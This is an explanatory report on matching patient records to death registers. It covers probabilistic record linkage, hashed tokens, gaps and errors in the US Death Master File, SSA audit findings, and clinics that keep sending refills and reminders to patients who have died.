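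Birth dates are stable enough to help narrow the search for a matching record. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* (Cardinal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) tested linkage software on four patient databases at an English health trust. By default, the program compares two people only if at least two of the day, month and year of birth agree. For databases of about 217,000 and 619,000 people, this rule reduced 134 billion possible comparisons to an estimated 860 million, and the job took 44 minutes. Only about 0.03% of people had birth dates that differed by more than one component between two of the databases, so the rule would miss very few true matches.

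### Where m and u come from

Estimating u is fairly easy. Two records picked at random from large files almost certainly belong to different people, so the share of random pairs with the same surname is close to u for surnames. Estimating m is harder because it requires pairs known to belong to the same person.

One way to estimate m is from error rates. If 2% of surnames in each file contain a mistake and 1% of people changed their surname between the two records, the chance that a person's surname agrees is about 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.95, the value in the table above.

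Cardinal and colleagues could measure the rates directly because their databases contained National Health Service numbers, which identify a person uniquely. Among 126,904 people who appeared in both of the largest databases, surnames differed for 4.9%, first names for 2.4%, birth dates for 0.5% and recorded sex or gender for 0.3%. Among those with a single postcode in each database, the postcode differed for 31%, since people move house. For the clinic, a different address is therefore only weak evidence that a death notice belongs to someone other than Mr Doyle.

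Without such a number, a program has to estimate m and u from the unlabelled files. Fellegi and Sunter showed that three independent fields are enough. True pairs tend to agree on all three, while strangers who share a surname usually differ on the other two. The program counts how often each combination of agreements occurs, which gives seven equations with seven unknowns: m and u for each field, and the number of true pairs. Many programs now use expectation maximisation instead. It starts with guesses for m and u, calculates how likely each pair is to match, re-estimates m and u from those probabilities, and repeats until the values settle. Fellegi and Sunter warned that such estimates can vary a lot when the files are small. They suggested splitting the files at random and checking whether the halves give similar answers.

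A single u for all surnames is also too crude. Winkler points out in *Frequency-Based Matching in the Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage* that agreement on a rare surname distinguishes people better than agreement on a common one. In the worked example, one person in 1,000 shares Mr Doyle's surname. If it were one in 100, full agreement would give odds of 82 to 1 instead of 821 to 1. But a program can mistake a misspelling that occurs once in a register for an extremely distinctive surname, so Cardinal and colleagues set a minimum frequency of 5 in a million.

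Fields can also partly agree. In Cardinal and colleagues' data, 93% of the birth dates that differed did so in only one component, such as the day. These near misses were about 0.73 times as common among true pairs as among strangers, so they are little evidence either way. If the register lists a man with Mr Doyle's name and a birth date one digit off, a program that classes dates only as "same" or "different" would calculate a 0.1% probability of a match. That is below the clinic's lower threshold, so the clinic would reject the record. With the ratio of 0.73, the probability is 2.4%, and a person would review the record.

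When a program gets the frequencies wrong, its answers can contradict each other. Cardinal and colleagues imagine a population of 100 people in which two are called Alice, so a record for "Alice" has a 50% chance of belonging to each of them. If the program underestimates how common the name is by a factor of ten, it gives each Alice a probability of 91%. Their software can therefore require the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin.

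In practice, a search for the right record often returns several plausible candidates. Muennig, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *The general social survey-national death index*, linked a US survey to death certificates, mostly without Social Security numbers. The index returned at least one candidate death for 22,062 respondents and more than one for 16,501 of them, with as many as 1,200 for one respondent.

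### When the fields are not independent

Adding up weights is correct only if the fields are independent both among pairs of records from the same person and among pairs from different people. This means that a first name shared by two different people must not make their other fields more likely to match, and that an error in one field must not make an error in another more likely when both records belong to the same person.

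Sex and first name break this condition. Two strangers who are both called John are almost certainly both men, so their agreement on sex adds almost no evidence. Removing it from the worked example halves the odds, from 821:1 to about 415:1. The National Center for Health Statistics avoids most of this problem by linking men and women separately, and Cardinal and colleagues use different first-name frequencies for each.

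Relatives are harder to tell apart. Suppose Mr Doyle is alive but his twin brother has died. The register's entry for the brother agrees with Mr Doyle's clinic chart on surname, birth date and sex, and differs only in first name. The formula gives a 48% probability that the entry is Mr Doyle's, because it treats the shared surname and birthday as separate coincidences when both result from the brothers being twins. Newcombe and colleagues ran into a similar problem when two brothers had married two sisters, because both couples had the same pair of surnames.

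Errors can also occur together. Someone who marries may change their surname and address in the same month, and the program then counts the marriage as two pieces of evidence against a match.

Fellegi and Sunter believed, but did not test, that their method would tolerate such departures fairly well if the files held enough identifying information. Their belief is more plausible for ranking pairs from best to worst than for the exact probabilities, and a clinic that uses those probabilities to decide about somebody's medicine needs to know how far off they are.

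### Exact-match rules and hashed tokens

Many organisations use a fixed rule instead of weights. *CenSoc* (Breen, Osborne and Goldstein, 2023) links the 1940 US census to Social Security death records. It requires an exact match on standardised first and last names, and on place of birth where the death file has it, but allows ages to differ by up to two years. The researchers chose this strict rule because they cared more about avoiding false matches than about finding every death. *Early mortality experience in a large military cohort* (Hooper, Gackstetter and colleagues, 2010) accepted a death if two of three items agreed exactly: Social Security number, full name and full date of birth.

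Rules like these are easy to explain and check. According to the Statistical Society of Canada, their main weaknesses are that one wrong value can prevent a link that all the other values support, and that a rule that counts agreements produces ties, because it counts a shared sex as much as a shared date of birth. The two-of-three rule is less prone to these problems because each of its items is strong evidence of a match. It would find the woman with the new surname if the clinic had her Social Security number. Without the number, it would miss her because her full name no longer agrees.

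Organisations that aren't allowed to exchange names often compare hashed tokens instead. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that can't practically be reversed. Two organisations that use the same function and the same secret key get the same token from the same details, so they can match records without revealing names. But as *Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters* (2009) notes, the tokens match only if the original details are identical. Changing one letter of a surname produces a completely different token.

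To allow for errors, organisations make several tokens from different combinations of details. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* (2026) used five to link patients to the Social Security Administration's list of deaths:

| Details in the token | What a match on it was worth |
|---|---|
| Surname, first initial, sex, birth date | Enough only together with the next token |
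| Soundex codes of surname and first name, sex, birth date | Enough only together with the previous token |
| Surname, first name, sex, birth date | Enough alone |
| Social Security number, sex, birth date | Enough alone |
| Social Security number, first name | Enough alone |

These combinations can still match records when a first name is slightly misspelled. They don't help with the woman who married unless both files contain her Social Security number, because every other combination includes her surname. A wrong digit in the birth date prevents a match on four of the five.

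Tokens can carry more information. Cardinal and colleagues' software sends hashes of a name, of how it sounds and of its first two letters, along with how common each one is. The receiving side can then calculate weights almost as if it had the names. Another technique, the Bloom filter, hashes overlapping fragments of a name, so that similar names produce similar codes. The extra detail weakens privacy, because a surname's frequency hints at what it is. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* (2025) describes this conflict between accurate linkage and the risk of identifying patients as one of the main difficulties in using tokens. All such schemes also depend on the key staying secret. There are only about a billion possible National Health Service numbers, so anyone with the key could hash them all and look up the tokens.

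### Whose deaths go unmatched

Missed matches are more common in some groups, most clearly women. In Cardinal and colleagues' data, surnames differed between the two largest databases for 6.8% of women and 2.2% of men. The odds of a correct link were about 1.9 times as high for men as for women, after adjusting for age, ethnicity and several other factors. Of the people the program failed to link correctly, 65% had completely different surnames in the two databases.

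A program can use a different m for each sex, but this helps little. With those mismatch rates in the worked example, a woman whose surname differs has a 5.5% probability of being the person in the register, and a man has a 1.9% probability. Another piece of evidence, such as a surname at birth, helps more. The US death index includes the father's surname, which the National Center for Health Statistics treats as an alternative surname for the person who died. Breen and colleagues used fathers' surnames to find women who were unmarried in 1940. The Death Master File, the Social Security Administration's list of reported deaths, doesn't include the father's surname, and the dataset that Breen and colleagues built from it contains only men.

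The evidence on ethnicity is less consistent. Hooper and colleagues cite earlier US studies in which searches of the national death index were more likely to find the deaths of White people than those of other groups. In Brazil, *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research* reports that people whose birth records could be linked to a large national cohort were more often White, urban and better educated. In England, however, Cardinal and colleagues found that Black patients and those of mixed ethnicity were more likely than White patients to be linked correctly, while Asian patients did not differ clearly. People in poorer areas, younger people and those with no recorded ethnicity were slightly less likely to be linked correctly.

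These results are compatible if the causes are names, addresses and record-keeping, which vary from country to country. But they mean that a clinic cannot assume an error rate from elsewhere holds for its own patients.

Barboi and colleagues' study from Indiana is the most recent and includes the Death Master File. Sensitivity, the share of true pairs that the program found, ranged from 70% to 97% across age groups and databases. In every age group it was lower for the Death Master File than for the two other sources with comparable data. The researchers attribute the differences by age mostly to how the databases record birth dates. For race, the abstract gives a range of 85% to 99%, but the results section gives 58% to 99%, so the size of the worst gap is unclear. A clinic would most like to know whether deaths in one ethnic group are harder to find in the Death Master File than deaths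 in another, but the study cannot show this because its copy of the file contained no information on race or ethnicity.

A low average error rate can hide a high rate for a particular group. If the clinic's program misses 3% of deaths overall but 10% among recently married women, those women's families will receive far more than their share of reminders addressed to patients who have died.

### Missed deaths against false ones

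Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches and increases missed ones. Cardinal and colleagues measured this by linking their four databases to one another in every combination and checking the results against National Health Service numbers. The table shows averages for three settings. At the strictest setting, the best candidate also had to exceed the runner-up by a factor of 3.3 million.

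| Odds required for a match | No match declared, per 1,000 people who were in both databases | Wrong person, per 1,000 matches declared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 20 | 9.7 |
| 148 to 1 | 35 | 2.5 |
| 3.3 million to 1 | 265 | 0.8 |

Raising the odds required to accept a match from even to 148 to 1 removes about three quarters of the wrong matches but increases the number of missed people by 15 per 1,000. Raising them further, to 3.3 million to 1, adds another 230 missed people per 1,000 and removes fewer than two wrong matches per 1,000.

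The bottom row also shows that the calculated odds can be far from the truth. At odds of 3.3 million to 1, almost no matches should be wrong, but about one in 1,200 was. Some of these apparent errors may be correct matches, because matches were checked against National Health Service numbers and a person occasionally has two. Dependence between the fields and badly estimated frequencies probably explain part of the rest.

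For a clinic searching a death register, false matches would probably make up a larger share. Roughly 60% of the people in one of the English databases were also in the largest one, so most searches had a correct match to find. Most of the clinic's patients are alive, and a search for a living patient can only end in no match or a false one.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. If wrongly recording a death does 20 times as much harm as missing one, linking is worthwhile only when the odds of a match are better than 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. These figures assume that the probabilities are accurate. The National Center for Health Statistics found that a cut-off of 0.855, rather than 0.5, gave the fewest false and missed deaths in total, a measure that treats both mistakes as equally bad. Cardinal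 and colleagues gave wrong matches 20 times the weight of missed ones, and their best threshold was 148 to 1. Both results suggest that linkage scores tend to be too high, and that a clinic should test its threshold on patients whose status it knows before using it.

More identifying information improves the tradeoff between missed matches and false ones. Muennig and colleagues studied 927 survey respondents whose Social Security numbers closely matched a death record. The index's own scoring classed 860 of them as dead. When the researchers hid the numbers and applied their own rules to the other details, they identified only 784. The clinic would gain more from asking patients for the last four digits of their Social Security numbers than from fine-tuning the threshold. Two strangers share those digits about once in 10,000 cases, so if the digits matched, the probability that the record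 belongs to the woman with the new surname would rise from 4% to above 99%.

The clinic can set a lower threshold for delaying a reminder than for ending a prescription. At 4%, the woman with the new surname would keep her prescriptions, and the clinic would hold her next reminder until someone had called her. If she answers, the caller can also ask about her surname.

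## How death registers miss deaths and record false ones

Even perfect matching can't find Mr Doyle's death if the register doesn't list it, and it will link a false death record to a living patient's chart. Both errors occur in the United States, and government auditors have measured how often.

The Death Master File comes from the Social Security Administration, which collects death reports so that it can stop paying pensions and other benefits to people who have died. The agency warns in *Requesting SSA's Death Information* that its records are not a complete list of the country's deaths.

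### How a death reaches the register

When Mr Doyle dies, his daughter or the funeral home can report it straight to the agency. Banks, postal authorities and other government bodies send reports too. *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025) quotes a 2008 audit which found that the agency considers reports from relatives and funeral homes verified and posts them immediately. It has to check reports from third parties, such as the agency that runs Medicare, before recording them.

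State reports take a longer route, which the agency's auditors, the Office of the Inspector General (SSA OIG), describe in *Rejection of State Death Reports* (2025). The funeral home first checks Mr Doyle's name, birth date and Social Security number online against the Numident, the agency's database of everyone with such a number. The state registers the death and sends the agency an electronic report with the result of that check. A program then checks the report for duplicates, formatting errors and any disagreement with the online check. If the details weren't checked online or didn't match, the program also compares the report with the Numident. It rejects the report at the first error. If it finds none, it adds the date of death to the Numident and stops Mr Doyle's benefits.

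Deaths on the Numident go into the Death Master File, which has a full and a public version. Only the full file includes deaths that states reported, and the law restricts that file to certain federal and state agencies. The National Technical Information Service (NTIS), part of the Commerce Department, sells the public file to certified buyers such as banks and credit companies.

The National Center for Health Statistics compiles a separate register, the National Death Index, from death certificates. CDC's *National Death Index* calls it the most complete source of US death information but says it can be used only for health research.

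| | Full Death Master File | Public Death Master File | National Death Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths reported by states | Included | Left out | Included |
| Who can use it | Certain federal and state agencies | Certified buyers, including private companies | Health researchers, for statistics only |
| When a death appears | Depends on each agency's data agreement | In a weekly release, once the agency has recorded the death | In a preliminary file after the year ends; the final file takes at least 12 months more |
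| Can the clinic use it to stop a reminder? | No | Yes | No |

The clinic can use only the public file, which costs about $3,000 at first and $7,000 a year for each user, according to *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region*. If the agency receives only the state's report, Mr Doyle will never appear in that file. A researcher studying the clinic's patients could find him in the Index, but not before January, almost seven months after his death.

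### How many deaths the registers miss

Before November 2011, the Death Master File was fairly complete. Sohn, Arnold and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy and completeness of mortality data in the Department of Veterans Affairs*, checked a random sample of 3,000 veterans for deaths between 1999 and 2002. The file listed 269 of the 292 deaths they found in the Index, a sensitivity of 92.1%. Earlier studies they cite found sensitivities between 83% and 95%.

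The agency then removed protected state records from the public version because the Social Security Act restricts their disclosure. In *Change in Public Death Master File Records*, NTIS told users to expect to lose about 4.2 million of the file's 89 million records and to get about 1 million fewer new records each year. The yearly loss matters more to a clinic, which wants to know about recent deaths. In testimony to Congress, SSA OIG (2012) reported that the file was gaining about 1.3 million records a year, so it would have gained about 2.3 million without the change. If the file had listed 92% of deaths before the change, it listed roughly half of new deaths afterward.

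The share has probably fallen since. In 2008, most death reports came from funeral homes, friends and relatives, but by 2025 the agency named the states as its main source. As state reports replace direct ones, the public file omits more deaths that the full file still includes. Berwyn Group, which sells death-record services, put the public file's coverage at 16% of deaths in 2025. The company has a commercial interest in a low figure, but a decline is plausible.

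| Register | Deaths studied | Share listed |
|---|---|---|
| Death Master File | Veterans, 1999–2002 | 92.1% |
| Death Master File | Earlier studies cited by Sohn and colleagues | 83–95% |
| Public file | Several studies, not separated at 2011 | 71–83% |
| Public file | Soon after November 2011 | About half (estimated above) |
| Public file | 2025, according to Berwyn Group | 16% |
| National Death Index | Several studies | 87–97% |

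The two ranges for "several studies" come from *Concordance*. The one for the public file is probably too high for recent deaths.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients the clinic has gone longest without seeing have died. A register with 92% sensitivity would miss 4 of those deaths, one with 50% would miss 25, and one with 16% would miss 42. Mr Doyle's absence from the public file is therefore very weak evidence that he is alive, though a match would be a good reason to telephone his household.

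Registers also miss deaths more often in some groups than in others. In *Mortality ascertainment of participants in the National Wilms Tumor Study* (2007), Cotton, Peterson and colleagues searched the Index for 789 people who had kidney cancer as children and were known to have died. The search found 709 of them, or 89.9%. It found 96.7% of the deaths when they had a Social Security number and 87.8% when they didn't. It found 76.4% of the deaths among Hispanic patients and only 13 of the 23 among patients born abroad, many of whom had presumably gone home after treatment.

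Cotton and colleagues also searched the Index for 2,351 former patients they had lost touch with. They expected about 79 deaths in this group, based on death rates in the rest of the study, but the Index returned 18. The expected number may be too high, because researchers tend to hear that someone has died more readily than that someone is well. But they also suspect that the Index tends to miss the deaths of people who drop out of contact. That would be a problem for clinics, which need a register most for the patients they have lost touch with.

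Combining sources helps find missed deaths. Sohn and colleagues merged the Death Master File with Medicare data and two veterans' databases, and the merged data included 98.3% of the deaths in the Index. However, the number of people listed as dead who had no death recorded in the Index rose from three to five.

### Old deaths that nobody entered

In *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), SSA OIG counted 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no death recorded in the Numident. The Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000 people aged 100 or older were living in the United States. If the database were right, 13.3 million living people would have been older than the oldest known person in the world. The auditors believe that most of the 18.9 million died decades ago, before electronic reporting.

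The agency had already recorded some of these people's deaths elsewhere. About 1.7 million people had more than one Social Security number, and staff had entered the death under only one. For another 623,000, staff had stopped the payments and recorded the death in the payment records but not on the Numident. The clinic would make the same mistake if a nurse cancelled Mr Doyle's appointments but left his chart unchanged.

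The auditors recommended filling in the missing deaths, and the agency refused. It replied that almost none of these people received payments, that the work would take staff away from serving people who did, and that a mass update could mark living people as dead. For most of the records, it had no report of a death. An earlier estimate put the cost at $5.5 million to $9.7 million. The agency suggested that organisations using its data could presume death from age.

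About 44,000 of the 18.9 million were receiving payments, fewer than the number of living centenarians, so the missing dates did not mean that millions of dead people were drawing pensions. Fortune (2025) also reports that since 2015 the agency has automatically stopped payments to anyone older than 115. But other people could misuse the numbers. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and individuals reported about $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older. The auditors said outside organisations may not have accurate birth dates, which they would need to presume anyone dead. They saw little risk in presuming the death of people born in the 1800s who had neither worked nor received payments for more than 50 years.

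In March 2025 the agency changed course and announced in *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025) that it was correcting missing dates of death. According to Fox Business' *DOGE works to clean up Social Security database*, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration team working inside federal agencies, counted 12.3 million people listed as 120 or older, and the agency marked the first 3.2 million of them as dead within two weeks. By 19 April, according to Berwyn Group, nearly 11 million people born in 1905 or earlier had appeared in the public file. The age limit left out about 5.6 million people in the 2023 audit who were born between 1907 and 1920.

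Presuming that a 120-year-old has died is safe as long as the birth year is right. If a clerk typed 1904 for 1994, the agency would presume a living person dead. The agency is more cautious with people aged 90 or over who still receive benefits. When Medicare data show that someone has not used the programme for three years or more, staff try to interview that person before deciding anything.

### Real deaths that a program rejected

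Between November 2018 and October 2022, states sent SSA about 13.7 million death reports. Its program accepted about 12.2 million and rejected about 1.5 million, or 11%. SSA OIG calls these rejections appropriate, meaning only that the program followed its rules. About 773,000 of the rejected reports contained incorrect information or duplicated an earlier report. The other roughly 702,000 were valid and covered about 655,000 people who had died.

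Even the 773,000 may include some real deaths that the agency had not yet recorded. The program could not match about 444,000 of those reports to anyone on the Numident because they contained a misspelled name, a wrong birth date or a wrong number. The auditors accept that some of these may still have described the right person.

| Why the program rejected a valid report | People affected | What would have helped |
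|---|---|---|
| The report disagreed with the online check, for example over the date of the check | 605,000 | Comparing the report with the Numident itself |
| The Social Security number had a small error, such as one wrong digit or swapped digits | 35,000 | Searching for similar numbers with the same name and birth date |
| Other reasons, such as a missing death certificate number | 15,000 | Dropping the requirement, which the agency could not explain |

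In the largest group, the name, birth date and Social Security number on the report matched the Numident. The program rejected these reports because of a paperwork detail unrelated to whether the person had died.

The auditors estimate that, as a result, the agency paid $327 million to about 16,000 people after their deaths, including about $126,000 to one of them. They expected it to pay another $108 million over the next 12 months unless it corrected the records. They also estimated 199,000 hours of extra staff work, costing about $12 million. The damage would have been greater if the agency had not received other reports of some of the deaths. By the time of the audit, about 445,000 of the 655,000 people had a date of death on the Numident, often because an employee had entered it by hand.

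In 2020, the auditors had recommended that the program compare such reports with the Numident before rejecting them. The agency agreed but did not make the change, citing a lack of resources. It also warned that looser rules could cut off benefits to living people. That concern is fair, but the auditors found no reports about living people in their sample, which included 100 people the agency was still paying, the group in which mistaken reports should be most likely. The auditors' cost estimates still depend on the agency confirming the deaths.

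Rejecting a doubtful report is reasonable if somebody then investigates it, but often nobody did. The agency sends the state a code explaining the rejection and asks it to correct and resubmit some reports. States successfully resubmitted reports for only 17% of the 655,000 people. SSA OIG's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026) adds that the program does not alert agency staff when a death report fails to match. A similar system for prisoners puts unmatched reports on a list for employees to check.

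Two cases in that audit show what the missing alert can cost. In January 2023, the program rejected a death report because of a spelling difference, like "Ginnie" versus "Jinnie", that staff could have accepted under the agency's rules. The agency then overpaid about $46,908. A month later, the program rejected a report with the first and last names reversed, and the agency overpaid about $83,018. Staff had added both deaths by March 2026, after the auditors pointed them out.

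The auditors found a way to match all 30 of the reports they examined, 10 of which were death reports. They chose the 30 by judgement, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of all rejected reports a better program would match. More generally, the agency could not produce a risk assessment for any of the five matching systems the auditors reviewed. It had never written down how many false matches it would accept to avoid a missed one, a choice that has to be made before setting any linkage threshold. Rejections have not become rarer. In fiscal years 2021 to 2025, which partly overlap with the earlier audit, the program failed to verify about 12% of state reports.

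The clinic's agent should therefore treat a rejected death report as unresolved. If an entry for Mr Doyle fails a check because of one digit, the agent should both hold his next reminder and pass the case to a named member of staff, with a deadline for calling the household.

### Living people recorded as dead

The Social Security Administration added 5.6 million deaths to its Numident database in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of them (0.22%) were wrong, according to SSA OIG's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). The causes include mistyped Social Security numbers and mistaken reports from relatives, banks and other government agencies.

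The harm spreads because so many organisations use the file. The agency stops the person's benefits, and the auditors also list closed bank accounts, refused credit, difficulty finding work and delayed tax refunds. To correct the record, the person has to visit a Social Security office with identification. The agency then provides a letter to show to banks, employers and doctors, since each may hold its own copy of the error.

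The figure of 5.6 million is far above the little over 3 million death reports the agency normally receives in a year. The auditors do not explain the difference, but the agency was probably also entering old deaths. Berwyn Group's *Another wave of changes hits the SSA Death Master File* counted 1.074 million records that appeared in the public file around Labor Day 2025, 96% of them for deaths before 2010. The additions of people born by 1905 probably account for some of the rest. Berwyn Group counted nearly 11 million of those additions, so they can't all be in the total, and the two counts must follow different rules.

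Old deaths make the error rate look lower because they enlarge the total, and few of the people in those records can still be alive to report an error. Dividing the 12,504 errors by 3 million reports gives a rate of about 0.4%.

Both rates also count only the errors that were discovered. A press release by SSA OIG (2026) says the agency "subsequently determined" that the 12,504 records were wrong. A pensioner whose payments stop will probably notice within weeks, but someone who receives no benefits may find out only when a bank or employer checks the file. An error made in December has also had little time to be discovered. Sohn and colleagues' study allows a rough comparison because it checked every listed death against a second register. Of the 272 veterans whom the Death Master File listed as dead, 3 (1.1%) had no death recorded in the Index. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate,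 and the Index may have missed a real death, but the comparison suggests that the official figure could be too low.

### Immigrants entered as dead in 2025

In April 2025, Axios' *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* reported that the Social Security Administration had added to its Death Master File more than 6,300 living immigrants who had held temporary permission to stay in the United States. A White House official told Axios that these immigrants were on the FBI's terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records.

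The agency later confirmed that it had added 6,231 people to its death records at the direction of Leland Dudek, then its acting commissioner, according to a statement quoted in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden (SSA OIG, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security had told the agency that these people's permission to stay had ended. In early June the agency stopped listing them as dead, and later that month it gave them a separate marker for people without current immigration status.

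A much larger plan seems never to have gone ahead. Jeremiah Schofield, a former senior official at the agency, told Congress in June 2026 that DOGE staff had wanted to mark as many as 2.7 million people as dead. According to the Miami Herald's *Social Security Denies Claim It Falsely Classified 2.7M People as Dead*, he said that he and his colleagues refused and that nobody had added those people by the time he left in October 2025. The agency also says it did not add them. FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026) quotes the current commissioner, Frank Bisignano, telling Congress that the agency has added no living people to the file since he arrived. Taken literally, his answer conflicts with the accidental errors in the June 2026 audit, but he had been asked about adding people knowingly.

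The auditors do not say whether their 12,504 errors include the 6,231 immigrants. If they do, this one decision accounts for about half of the year's known false deaths.

The clinic would have found these entries harder to catch than a typing error, because the names and numbers belonged to the right people and no matching rule would have rejected them. But the batch as a whole looked odd. Berwyn Group's *SSA Reverses Course on April DMF Additions* found more than 6,000 new entries that all gave 8 April as the date of death. A program that loads the file could flag such a spike and hold the entries until a person reviews them. NTIS has long told users to verify a listed death before acting against the person, and a phone call to the patient would have exposed the mistake.

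Berwyn Group later counted nearly 6,000 deletions from the public file, compared with a normal weekly average of about 200, and found about 407 of the April entries still there. A clinic's software has to process deletions as well as additions, or every error the agency corrects will stay in the clinic's records.

### Recording why a death was removed

The June 2026 audit was mainly about how the agency corrects false deaths. The auditors identified 24,219 people receiving benefits who had at least one false death on record between 2020 and 2024, and examined the corrections for a random sample of 175. In 78 cases, or 45%, staff had not documented why the death was recorded or why they removed it. In 61 of those cases, the required entry did not exist. In two further cases, staff had not updated the payment records to restore benefits.

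The cause seems to have been that the agency's policy for handling living people listed as dead does not mention its separate procedure for documenting the correction. An employee who follows only the policy may not know that they must record a reason.

Without the reason, staff cannot tell whether another death report for the same person repeats the old mistake or describes a real death. The agency also cannot work out which kinds of error are most common, which it needs to know to prevent them.

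The clinic's agent could run into this within a week. Suppose the public file lists a patient as dead, but a nurse reaches him by phone. If she deletes the date of death from his chart, the agent will restore it the next time it compares the chart with the file. She should instead keep the entry and mark it as wrong, recording the date of the call, how she confirmed his identity and, if she can find out, where the error came from. The agent can then ignore the entry when it sees it in the file again.

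The note should apply only to that entry. If the nurse instead set a permanent flag to ignore all reports of this patient's death, the agent would also ignore the true one. A later report with a different date of death, or from a different source, should prompt another call.

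## Health records that go out of date unnoticed

The clinic's agent reads Mr Doyle's chart before it searches a death register, and for a routine refill it may read only the chart. A few health systems have compared their charts with outside records to see how many dead patients they still list as alive. The most detailed comparison comes from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

### Refills and reminders for the dead

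In *Consequences of a Health System Not Knowing Which Patients Are Deceased* (2023), Wenger, Sanz Vidorreta and colleagues followed 11,698 seriously ill patients of 41 UCLA clinics for up to two years. All of them had seen a primary care doctor at least twice in the previous year, so the clinics should have known them well. By 19 December 2022, the clinics had recorded 2,920 patients as dead. The researchers checked the rest against California's public death file and found that another 676 had died.

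Of these 676 patients, 541 (80%) had an open appointment or some other contact after their death. The table leaves out contacts about the death itself, such as condolence calls.

| Contact after the patient's death | Number |
|---|---|
| Letters about preventive care, such as flu vaccination or cancer screening | 920 |
| Messages through the patient website | 338 |
| Appointments still open | 310 |
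| Other letters | 226 |
| Telephone calls | 221 |
| Orders for vaccines and other care | 184 |
| Refill requests | 130 |

The researchers read a random tenth of the charts, 71 in all, to estimate how many contacts to leave out. In those charts, 26 of the 50 telephone calls made after a patient's death were about the death. Some staff had clearly spoken to the family, yet the chart still listed the patient as alive.

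*Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased* (Sanz Vidorreta, Dudley and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 130 refill requests covered 146 medications, including blood thinners and drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure. Clinicians authorised refills for 88 of the medications, rejected 57 and left one unanswered. The researchers presume that pharmacies had generated the requests automatically. They found no evidence of harm but could not tell whether anyone had collected the drugs.

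Some clinicians rejected refill requests because they knew the patient had died. Others rejected them because the patient had not come in recently or had missed a blood test, so rules meant for living patients also stopped some refills for patients who had died. The clinic's agent could apply the same rules before it sends an order for Mr Doyle.

Of the 8,778 patients in the study not recorded as dead, 676 (7.7%) had died. Those 676 make up 19% of the 3,596 known deaths. A common misreading is that about 20% of the patients recorded as alive had died, and it appears even in the university's press release, UCLA Health's *About 20% of patients listed as alive in their electronic health records*.

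The 19% is the chance that the charts miss a death, while the 7.7% is the chance that a patient listed as alive is dead. The second figure depends heavily on how ill the patients are. Suppose a clinic with healthier patients also misses 19% of deaths, but only 10 of its 1,000 patients have died. About two of the patients it lists as alive are dead, or 0.2%.

### Why the true number is probably higher

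The UCLA researchers scored each possible match from 0 to 24, based on first and last name, middle initial, gender and birth date. They accepted only scores of 23 or above, which required everything except the middle initial to agree exactly. A patient whose chart had a nickname, a misspelling or a former surname would not have matched. Patients who died outside California would not have matched either, because the file covers only that state.

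In the English databases that Cardinal and colleagues linked, about 8% of people had a surname, first name, birth date or sex that differed between two databases. If UCLA's charts differed from the death file as often, exact matching would have missed roughly 60 deaths in addition to the 676.

The loss is probably uneven across groups. The charts missed 20.1% of the known deaths among women and 17.6% among men. Sanz Vidorreta and colleagues state the reverse in their discussion, but their tables clearly show this difference. Women change their surnames more often, so the strict match probably also missed more of their deaths, and the real gap may be wider. The charts were also more likely to miss the deaths of older patients and those from poorer areas, but race and ethnicity made no clear difference.

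Strict matching still produced at least one false match. The researchers first found 677 matches, but one of those patients had 317 contacts with the health system after the supposed date of death, while the others averaged 3.9. A chart review confirmed that this patient was alive. The reviewers found no living patients in their sample of 71 charts, but for 27 of them they had no direct evidence of death and inferred it from severe illness followed by no further care. A few of the remaining 676 patients may therefore be alive, but probably fewer than the number of deaths that the match missed.

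### Deaths already noted in the chart

The same 71 charts show where evidence of a death was available.

| Where reviewers found evidence | Charts |
|---|---|
| In the patient's own chart, as a death certificate, discharge summary or note | 23 |
| In another health system's linked records | 7 |
| In an obituary | 12 |
| Death confirmed, but on a different or uncertain date | 2 |
| No direct evidence, only severe illness and no further care | 27 |

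In the first 23 cases (32%), the evidence had reached the health system but not the field that other staff and programs read. Suppose Mr Doyle's daughter calls the clinic and a receptionist types "daughter rang, patient passed away in June" into the notes. If the refill program reads only the status field, which still contains "alive", it will send the refill order.

The clinic can fix this without buying new data. A program could search incoming notes and documents for mentions of a death and prompt a member of staff to update the patient's status. The program shouldn't change the status itself, because a note like "mother died in June" might be about the patient's mother.

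If the 32% holds for all 676 patients, UCLA already had evidence of about 220 of the deaths. Recording those deaths in the right field would have reduced the share of missed deaths from 19% to about 13%. The health system needed outside information to learn of most of the others.

California has some of that information in a fuller death file that includes Social Security numbers, but the law releases it only for law enforcement or preventing fraud, so financial institutions can get it but health systems cannot. Wenger told UCLA Health that this makes the gap "an easily solvable problem". Changing the law may be easy, but the clinic would still have to match each death to the right chart.

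### Two health systems and a register

UCLA's patients were in regular contact with their doctors, which should have made their deaths easier to notice. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* covered a much broader group of patients in San Antonio, Texas, and compared two health systems' records with the Death Master File for 2007 to 2020. Of the 904,581 patients known to both systems, 19,691 were listed as dead in at least one of the three sources, but only 209 of those, or about 1%, were listed as dead in all three.

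| Source | Deaths listed | Deaths listed by no other source |
|---|---|---|
| Health system A | 14,659 | 10,697 |
| Health system B | 3,951 | 1,017 |
| Death Master File | 5,295 | 3,972 |

System A listed 11,768 patients as dead whom system B did not. Part of this gap arose because about 41% of these patients had stopped going to B at least a year earlier but had kept going to A. B's records would have looked the same whether a patient had died or changed hospitals.

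Some of the remaining disagreement comes from gaps in the Death Master File, but the health systems also missed most of the deaths the file did include. System A had recorded only 1,280 of those 5,295 deaths (24%), and system B only 252 (5%).

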